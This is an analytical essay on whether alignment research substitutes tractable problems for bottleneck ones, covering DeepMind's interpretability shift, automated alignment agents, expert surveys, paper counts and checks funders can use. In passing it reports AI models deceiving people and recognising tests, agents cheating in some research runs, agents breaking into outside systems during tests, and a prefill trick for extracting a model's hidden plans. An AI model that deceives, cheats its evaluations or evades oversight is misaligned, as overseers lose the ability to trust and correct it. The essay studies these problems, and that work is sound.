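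The team made the change partly because newer models deceive people and recognize tests, so researchers can now study behavior that was once hypothetical. Complete reverse-engineering also still looked very distant. The team wanted work that would produce results within about ten years, and cared especially about the possibility that human-level AI would arrive in two to five. It regretted spending much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately while learning little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

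The post includes the objection "Aren't you just giving up?" The team answered that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI go well, which it thought did not require anything so ambitious.

A critic argued in 2026 that this approach would sacrifice understanding for scores. Looking inside a model takes extra work, the critic wrote, but researchers who do it would have to compete on the same tasks with people who treat the model as a black box. The projects that survived would be those that improved a number, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critic thought researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving scores.

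Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thought that reasoning about impact and quick results steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. He distinguished scientific work on alignment from engineering work and from work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians. He considered ambitious interpretability scientific, but thought the new kind was engineering in name and might in practice end up mostly as persuasion. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental approaches. He thought such work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

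The older research also had a score, which weakens the complaint about scores. Researchers spent years improving how closely autoencoders rebuilt activations, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether the tools were useful. The proxy tasks at least measure something that people want for its own sake, though they can still mislead, as the team itself warned. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it is about to lie could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

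The team's advice on timing is a greater risk. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is. Funders who renew grants by results drive people away from hard problems, and a very short deadline could likewise drive researchers away from hard ideas. The team says that researchers can respond to failure by trying another approach to the same problem, and that some areas need longer. An outsider could check from a list of projects whether researchers do return to the same problem.

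### Which conditions hold

The table applies the four conditions for tractability substitution to the whole field and to DeepMind's change of direction.

| Condition | The field, according to Wentworth and Soares | The field, according to its defenders | DeepMind's change, according to its critics | DeepMind's change, according to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Met | Met, though one reviewer would prefer a science without a fixed problem | Met | Met |
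| Shift | Met: most people work on something other than the bottleneck | Unclear, because nobody agrees on the bottleneck | Met: effort moved from understanding to scores | Not met: safe AI never depended on complete reverse-engineering |
| Pull | Met: easy work attracts people and funding whatever its value | Met in part, because of publication incentives | Met if scores decide which projects survive | Not met: usefulness for safety guides the choice |
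| Credit | Met: people call work on current models "alignment" | Met, and mostly deserved | Met | Met, with an open statement of what the team gave up |

There is little dispute that the mission and credit conditions are met. Soares complained that people studied minor features of current systems "while calling that 'alignment,'" and the people doing such work would agree that they count it toward the mission, because they think it belongs there.

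The pull condition is harder to judge, and DeepMind's retreat from autoencoders doesn't settle it. The team cut its effort on learning that the tools were less useful than it had hoped, which would count against the condition. But results had also become harder to get, so a team that cared only about getting results would have done the same. A more revealing case would be one where a proxy task was still producing excellent results when somebody showed that it had stopped tracking the North Star. The team says it would then change the task, but it has not reported such a case.

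Each side also suspects the other of following something besides the mission. Google DeepMind expects curiosity-driven science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. If that is right, ambitious interpretability, which was enjoyable to pursue even though its results were not easy to get, could itself be a substitution, like the earthquake physicists' work with blocks and springs.

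### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that work on an adjacent problem can do harm as well as fail to transfer. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognize it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system until the problem appears solved. They may release a system with an illegible problem because they do not see or understand the danger.

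Suppose a company has one legible problem, which will take three years to solve at the current pace, and one illegible problem, which will take five. The company releases its system as soon as it solves the legible problem, with two years of work left on the illegible one. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in one year, the company releases the system then, with four years of work left. In the terms of the break-even rule, transfer has become negative. If someone instead explains the illegible problem so well that the leaders refuse to release the system without a solution, they will wait the full five years. This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

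He acknowledges a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers may need to solve a legible problem first, such as aligning current models, to build the skills for a less legible one. In that case the work both brings release forward and makes progress on the harder problem, and its value depends on which effect is larger.

Dai's argument also assumes that leaders will hold back a system with an obvious flaw. A commenter doubted this, citing the $200 million contract the Pentagon announced with the AI company xAI about a week after its Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" scandal. If leaders release flawed systems anyway, solving legible problems does not hasten release, and the work is worth doing because it solves those problems. Leaders may well hold back a system for some flaws but not for others.

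Whether a problem is legible in this sense is different from whether researchers can measure it. An executive can easily grasp why a deceptive AI system would be dangerous even if nobody can measure deception well, and researchers may have a benchmark for a flaw that no executive has heard of. But legible problems are often measurable too, since a falling score on a chart is an easy way to persuade a leader that a problem is going away.

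### Research agents that need a score

Measurable problems have recently become much easier to work on, because AI systems can do some of the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results.

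The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving a single number. Researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in most simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

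For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct contest. They also excluded the 2.4% of agent runs in which they detected cheating.

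They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. They also gave a safety reason, citing an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because people may not notice the agents' mistakes. That argument supports giving agents checkable problems first, even if those problems are not the bottleneck.

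The price difference could still strengthen the pull toward checkable problems. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers. Suppose 80% of a field's results concern checkable problems, and agents multiply those results by ten while leaving the rest unchanged. The checkable share rises to about 98%, even if no one changes jobs. A funder who judges progress by the number of results would then think the field was doing extremely well.

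Cheap agents could also have the opposite effect, moving people toward problems without a benchmark. Once agents are covering the checkable problems, another human researcher adds little there and might do more good elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. That would free some human time but still keep people close to problems that have a score.

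Anthropic's other work in 2026 supports both sides of the dispute. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that also reduces measurable failures such as flattery, political bias and jailbreaks. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using agents on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, which is much closer to what the critics want. Even there, an agent that learns by trial and error needs some measure of success, so someone has to turn the problem into a version that can be scored, then ask how well solutions to that version transfer to the original problem.

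How people describe such results also affects how much credit the results get. The August study appears on Anthropic's website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic also cautioned that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The paper's title is more accurate, but a reader who sees only the website's headline may conclude that AI systems are now solving alignment.

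### How far today's results carry

The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the methods that work on today's models will still work on far more capable ones. Google DeepMind expects that if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will broadly resemble current language models. Soares expects the methods to fail when abilities suddenly spread to new domains. He would have much less reason to object to most current work if he became convinced that the methods would keep working, and DeepMind's proxy tasks would lose most of their value if its team became convinced that they would not.

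They also disagree about the chance of success on the hard problems. Wentworth says many physicists immediately see a way to approach them. Soares thought the problems were of normal difficulty and had received very little effort, but he also estimated that the theoretical research he favored would take a century at its recent pace. A low chance of success makes the easier work look better, but only if some of that work transfers to the hard problems.

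The methods still worked on models 4.7 times larger, which is evidence that they transfer across a small increase in size. This would not count against Soares's view, because he wrote in 2022 that it did not predict much more warning before the turn came. His view is therefore hard to test with ordinary results from larger models.

Researchers could also run more targeted tests. One commenter on the DeepMind post discussed getting secrets out of a model by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is," and letting it continue. This works well on current models, perhaps because they have not learned to resist it. Researchers could teach a model about the trick and see whether it still works, which would imitate one way future systems may differ from current ones.

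Anthropic also says it has not yet tested whether the improvements in a model's behavior last through extensive further training on unrelated tasks. If they disappeared, that would support Soares's worry with evidence from a system that people can still study safely. If they lasted, he could reply that the model was not yet capable enough for the turn to happen. For the result to count either way, he would have to say beforehand how large a gain in ability, with no loss of good behavior, would change his mind.

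## How to detect the substitution in an alignment portfolio

A funder has to decide which grants to renew before Soares and his critics settle how far today's methods will carry. A high share of tractable work in the portfolio doesn't prove substitution, because tractability is also a good reason to choose a problem. A field in which everyone chose wisely would still put many of its people where they could make progress.

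A more informative test is whether effort follows tractability more closely than tractability's value to the mission warrants, and whether effort stays in an area after evidence of poor transfer. This requires knowing each area's importance, tractability and level of effort, and how that effort changed after evidence about transfer appeared. Researchers have published some data on ratings and on effort in AI safety.

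### What 53 experts thought

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about importance and tractability separately. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

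- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million in extra, targeted investment over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

Neither definition quite fits this purpose. An area could rate highly on importance because it prevents cyberattacks with today's models, even if it did nothing to align systems more capable than people. An area that needs $100 million or ten years would rate poorly on tractability, even if that investment would eventually solve the problem.

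The table shows some of the areas where importance most exceeded tractability.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 2.00 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 1.57 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 1.50 |
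| Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 1.25 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 1.00 |

Six of the nine areas on the full list concern security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Much of the work that these experts considered important but hard is therefore security engineering, which is not what Wentworth and Soares mean when they complain that people avoid hard problems. Eliciting latent knowledge, which is closer to their concerns, has a gap half as large as access control's.

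The samples are very small. Access control had four raters, and a fifth who gave it 3 for importance and 4 for tractability would have cut the gap between the two scores from 2.0 to 1.4. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them. They also asked respondents to rate areas they had expertise in, and because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether respondents favored their own work. They describe the results as directional.

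An area's rank depends on its "promise," which is importance multiplied by tractability. Research on controlling untrusted models scores 17 (4.00 × 4.25) and access control about 13, even though the raters thought access control was more important. That may be the right order for someone with $10 million to spend. But promise does not account for how many people already work in an area, so it cannot show whether the area has too many or too few.

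### What researchers publish

Conference papers give a rough idea of where the effort goes. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva was studying whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety papers' abstracts named these communities. But the results also show how the 2,182 safety papers divide by main topic.

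Interpretability accounts for 34.9% of the papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluations (11), control (two) or biological risk (one). Control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites in its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

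That conclusion may be too strong, because the count leaves out much of the relevant work. It covers only the main conference tracks, not workshops, journals, preprints, company reports or the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities might well appear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, built a collection of 1,780 safety papers and deliberately added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts.

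The counts also depend on how papers are labeled. Silva's model assigned each paper one main topic from only its title and abstract, so a paper that used a model's internals to catch it lying could count as interpretability. If 5% of the 761 interpretability papers were really about deception, that would add 38 papers to the 28 already labeled as deception and raise deception's share from 1.3% to 3%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly avoided this problem by allowing up to three categories per paper.

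Every percentage also depends on the definition of safety, so a broader definition would change each topic's share even if the research were the same. Silva used a narrow definition that excludes most work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems. An earlier study had called 1,882 papers safety research, but Silva counted only 27.3% of them as safety research in the first screening.

### Tractable for whom?

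The survey and the paper count divide the field differently, but a few areas roughly match.

| Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Closest topic in the paper count | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | Interpretability | 761 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | Scheming and deception | 14 |
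| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | Control | 2 |
| Training stronger AI systems with help from weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | Scalable oversight | 113 |

The surveyed experts considered evaluations of deception both more important and more tractable than work on interpretability methods, yet there are about 54 interpretability papers for every paper on deception. Tractability, at least as the survey measured it, therefore can't explain why deception has so few papers.

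Classification may explain much of it. Timing may also contribute, because the papers go back to 2020, while the experts gave their ratings in early 2025, when researchers had more deception to study in newer models. And few university researchers have access to the unreleased models that some evaluations require.

Or the survey may have measured the wrong kind of tractability. Respondents estimated what $10 million would achieve in two years, but a doctoral student doesn't have $10 million and needs a paper that reviewers will accept. An area can be tractable for a well-funded institute and a poor choice for a student, or the reverse. To detect substitution, a survey should also have respondents estimate how likely a student would be to finish a publishable paper in the area within a year. If the number of papers closely followed those estimates and had little to do with importance, that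 would be a much better reason to suspect substitution than anything in the current data.

### How lopsided is too lopsided?

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what a good portfolio looks like. Suppose a field has four equally important areas with tractability ratings of 4.25, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.75, and they receive 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its papers. These shares are invented, and for now we treat papers as a measure of effort.

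The easiest area should get the most effort, but how much more depends on how quickly extra effort stops being useful. One common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the effort in an area adds the same amount of progress. If area i has tractability Tᵢ and a share xᵢ of the effort, the total value is

T₁ ln x₁ + T₂ ln x₂ + T₃ ln x₃ + T₄ ln x₄.

A little more effort in area i then adds value at the rate Tᵢ/xᵢ. In the best portfolio this rate is the same in every area, because otherwise moving someone from a low-rate area to a high-rate one would increase the total value. Each area's share should therefore be proportional to its tractability. The ratings add up to 14.25, so the easiest area should get 4.25/14.25, or about 30%, and the others about 28%, 23% and 19%.

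By this standard, the easiest area has twice its proper share and the hardest has about a quarter. The next researcher would add nearly eight times as much in the hardest area (2.75/5 = 0.55) as in the easiest (4.25/60 = 0.07). Anyone defending the actual shares under the same assumption would have to argue that the easiest area is nearly eight times as important as the hardest.

But they could also dispute the assumption. If progress grows with the square root of effort, doubling the effort in an area raises its output by 41%, and the best portfolio puts slightly more effort into the easy areas. If progress grows with effort to the power of 0.8, doubling the effort raises output by 74%, and the best share for the hardest area falls to about 5%, which is its current share.

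The calculation treats an area rated 4 as twice as tractable as one rated 2, but the experts rated only how strongly they agreed with a statement. If each extra point meant ten times as much progress for the same money, the hardest area would already have more than it should.

| | Rated 4.25 | Rated 4.0 | Rated 3.25 | Rated 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented share of papers | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
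| Best share, logarithmic returns | 30% | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| Best share, square-root returns | 35% | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| Best share, returns to the power of 0.8 | 47% | 35% | 12% | 5% |
| Best share, logarithmic returns, if each rating point means ten times the progress | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |

A tenfold step may sound extreme, but a recent exercise in setting priorities used steps of that size. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rate the importance of security projects from 1 to 5, and then converted ratings of 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of their scoring guide. They calculated a project's cost-effectiveness as

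average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Dividing by existing efforts works much like dividing by xᵢ in the example, since in both cases the next contribution is worth less where many people are already working. The formula can strongly favor easy projects. The most cost-effective project, a public collection of security resources, scored only 8.75 for importance. Secure hardware for running AI models scored 42.73 for importance but was about a hundredth as cost-effective.

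Paper counts add another distortion, because researchers in easy areas probably write more papers. Suppose each researcher in the invented field writes three papers a year in the easiest area, two in the next and one in each of the others. The four areas then have about 42%, 26%, 21% and 11% of the researchers, which is much less lopsided than their shares of papers. A funder should count people or money where possible.

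So a lopsided portfolio is a reason to investigate further, but it can't show why the effort is where it is. Five further checks can help, roughly in order of how soon they give an answer:

1. Ask for a written transfer claim for every line of work.
2. Get ratings from people outside the area.
3. Track which newcomers leave which problems.
4. See whether effort falls after bad news about transfer.
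5. See whether real incidents fall in thinly covered areas.

All of these checks produce false alarms. Suppose a funder supports 50 lines of work, and in ten of them people would continue regardless of what they learned about transfer. A check that catches 70% of such cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will flag seven of the ten and eight of the other 40, so more than half of the flagged lines are sound. If the funder applies a second check of the same quality to those 15, about five real cases and two false alarms remain. Most of the flags are now right, but the two checks together have missed half of the ten cases. The second check also helps this much only if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first.

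### A written claim for every line of work

The researchers on each line of work could write a page that names the bottleneck problem, explains which part of their results should still hold for much more capable systems, and describes a finding that would show that this part does not hold. Writing the page takes little effort, and it provides claims to test in the later checks.

Arb Research's yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety is already a partial model for such claims. Most of the research agendas in its 2025 edition come with a "theory of change," an explanation of how the work is supposed to help. Many entries also specify whether the work is meant for an average, pessimistic or worst case.

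Some of these explanations are specific enough to test. One line of work monitors the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to its entry, this depends on the written reasoning being accurate and on training not teaching the model to obscure it. Researchers can check both, and a funder would know which results would count against the work. Ordinary post-training at AI companies may occupy the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people. Its entry lists many assumptions, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, so a reader can at least see what has to be true for the work to transfer. According to the entry on strange behavior in language models, studying it could be key to a theory of how they think, which may be right but would be hard to refute.

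Arb Research wrote these summaries after spending about two hours on each entry, and its reviewers say they are specialists in almost none of the topics. A vague explanation may therefore be the reviewers' fault, so the researchers themselves should write the claims that a funder relies on.

This check will raise false alarms about exploratory work, since someone who has just noticed a surprising effect may not be able to say what it is good for. A funder could accept "we don't know yet" as an answer and set a date to review the work, as long as it limits the share of the portfolio in that category at any time.

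It will also miss substitution by people who write well. Anyone who has applied for grants can describe a connection to the mission, and a language model can now draft a convincing page in a minute. Keeping dated copies of each team's explanation would help. If the explanation changes after every disappointment while the team's daily work stays the same, the team is behaving like Wentworth's Carol. Teams also revise their explanations when they learn something, so the funder would need to check whether the experiments changed too.

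### Ratings from people outside the area

People who work on a problem know the most about it and have the most to lose from a low rating. The IAPS survey relied on experts in each area, which makes sense for judging tractability but is riskier for judging importance and transfer.

Gekker and colleagues had different people answer different questions. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of each project, seven others estimated the effort it would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work. A workshop participant who favored a project could exaggerate its importance but could not also understate the effort. If one group had answered every question, enthusiasm for a project might have raised all its scores. Only two areas made the study's top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

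An alignment funder could add a panel that uses the written claims to rate only transfer, meaning how much of a method's value would carry over to much more capable systems. Most members would come from other research areas, with a few from the area itself for comparison. If insiders estimated half and outsiders estimated a tenth, the funder could ask both groups which assumption they disagreed about.

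The raters should record their scores before they see anyone else's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a language model's scores for how papers engage with AI safety and AI ethics. Their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores when they found those reasons justified, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The revised scores may well be better, but they are no longer independent opinions, so a panel should keep both sets.

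Outsiders can raise false alarms because they don't understand the work or are competing for the same funding. They can also share the insiders' blind spots. Of the 43 people in the IAPS survey who described their background, 84% were in machine learning or computer science, so swapping raters between areas would mostly replace one rater with another from a similar background.

Separate panels don't remove financial interests either. Three people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*, including Gekker, work for a company that sells security testing and audits, and protocols for auditing AI companies were one of the two areas in both top tens. The paper discloses this in detail, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the recommendations. Auditing may deserve its rank, but a funder should know who benefits from that rank before acting on it.

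### Who leaves which problem

To detect the selection that unequal renewal rates produce, a funder needs to track people rather than papers. For each year's newcomers, it would record which problem they started on, whether they were still working on it two and four years later, and where those who left went.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. By number of papers, though, the topic did not shrink. It went from six papers to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Nearly all of the growth was in other topics. Interpretability and related work on understanding models grew from about 19 papers to more than 400.

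We can't tell from the counts whether the people who wrote the eight papers had also written the six. The field has a recruitment problem if the same few people stayed for years and nobody joined them, or a retention problem if a new group arrived each year and left. Much theoretical work may also appear on forums that the counts leave out.

Small samples will produce false alarms. Suppose eight of ten newcomers stay on an easy problem and five of ten stay on a hard one. Even if people were equally likely to stay on either, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time, so a funder would need to combine several years or several funders' records. People also leave hard problems for good reasons, which a funder might learn from exit interviews.

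The check will miss anyone who turned away from a hard problem before applying for a grant. It will also miss people who keep the name of their problem but change what they do. For example, a team may spend four years on "latent knowledge" and gradually move from cases where nobody can check the answer to cases where anyone can, while the records show it working on the same problem throughout.

### What happens after bad news

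A funder can test the pull condition when researchers learn that little of their work will transfer, which happens occasionally. For example, a method may fail on a new generation of models, or an independent group may show that a benchmark doesn't predict the behavior people care about. The funder could list such findings with their dates and compare how many people were on the affected line of work before each one and two years later.

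The allocation example gives a rough idea of how large the response should be. Suppose new evidence persuades everyone that work in the easiest area will help the mission only half as much as they had thought. With logarithmic returns, the area's weight falls from 4.25 to 2.125, and its best share falls from 30% to about 18%. If its actual share stayed at 60% or rose, the funder would have much stronger grounds for suspecting substitution than the 60% alone gave. This test doesn't depend much on how quickly returns diminish, because the share should fall under any of the assumptions in the table.

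Comparing the affected line of research with similar lines helps, because growth across the field can hide how researchers respond to bad news. If the number of people on the affected line rises from 40 to 50 while similar lines double, researchers may well be responding by choosing other topics. If it also doubles, the bad news seems to have made no difference.

Some lines of research will look unresponsive to bad news for innocent reasons. Doctoral students can't quickly abandon a thesis, so two years may be too short. The bad news may have been wrong, or the researchers may have found a way to fix the flaw. They may also agree that transfer is low but see even less hope elsewhere. The written claims are useful here because people who said in advance which finding would change their minds can't easily dismiss it later.

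The check also misses some cases. Effort may fall partly because the work has stopped producing results, as with the retreat from sparse autoencoders. People may also leave one easy problem for another that is no closer to the bottleneck.

Bad news is likely to appear only if somebody tests for transfer. A portfolio without such tests will look healthy on this check because it never has bad news to respond to, so a funder should also count the tests. If a line of work has produced 100 papers and none tried the method under conditions meant to resemble the bottleneck problem, the funder could pay for such a test directly.

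### Where real systems fail

Incidents are the slowest check, but they don't depend on what researchers think is important. If serious failures keep happening in areas with very little research, the field may have been working on the wrong problems. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. These failures are closer to control and access control than to the three topics that make up most of Silva's count.

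An incident in a thinly covered area can still be a false alarm. Someone may have configured a test badly, which calls for more careful engineering rather than a research program. Companies may also do much unpublished work on containing their own systems. And failures happen where people use AI most, which need not be where the dangers are largest.

Hindsight makes false alarms more likely, because once something has gone wrong it is easy to find a neglected topic that sounds related. A funder could guard against this by listing thinly covered areas beforehand, then asking someone who has not seen the list what kind of research would have prevented each incident.

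The misses are more worrying, because an incident becomes known only if someone notices and reports it, and a system that deceives people successfully may leave nothing to report. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, small failures may not give much warning. A year with few reported incidents is therefore weak evidence about whether the portfolio is sound, and it may even mean that research in the well-covered areas has worked.

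### Problems with no papers

The data sources share a bias that resembles the one a funder is trying to detect. Arb Research says it tries to include early work that is hard to describe, but admits that its reviewers "mostly capture legible work on legible problems," meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper.

The other sources have the same difficulty. Silva counted accepted papers. O'Brien and colleagues took their initial list of areas mainly from a published review, refined it with about 15 experts, and invited responses from researchers whose papers they had chosen to illustrate each area. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that the list had left out. Gekker and colleagues excluded purely conceptual pieces when they counted existing work on each project. A bottleneck problem that nobody has managed to write a paper on could be missing from all of these sources,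 in which case no calculation based on them would show that it was neglected.

Suppose the invented field has a fifth problem that nobody has listed, as important as the others but with a tractability of only 1.5. With logarithmic returns, it should get 1.5/15.75 of the effort, or about 9.5%, but it gets none. The exact figure means little because the logarithmic assumption breaks down at zero effort, where it implies an infinite loss. Still, a funder who used only the original list could fix every imbalance in the table without giving the fifth problem any effort.

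It would help to start from a list of problems instead of a list of papers. Many entries in the Shallow Review name the standard alignment problems that an agenda addresses, so a funder could group the agendas by problem. Many agendas, from debate to monitoring written reasoning, would fall under the problem that a highly capable system could fool its human supervisors. The work listed under the problem that such a system might naturally resist correction would be mostly theoretical. Wentworth, Soares and people who disagree with them could each add problems, and the funder would keep a problem on the list even if nobody was working on it.

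A row may be empty because people are avoiding the problem or because nobody knows how to begin. A funder could find out which by paying three capable people from different fields to work on it separately for six months, and by accepting a clear account of where they got stuck as a successful result. If all three got stuck at the same place, the problem's low tractability would be a good reason for the empty row. If one of them found a way to begin, the funder would have a proposal worth funding on a problem that no survey had listed.
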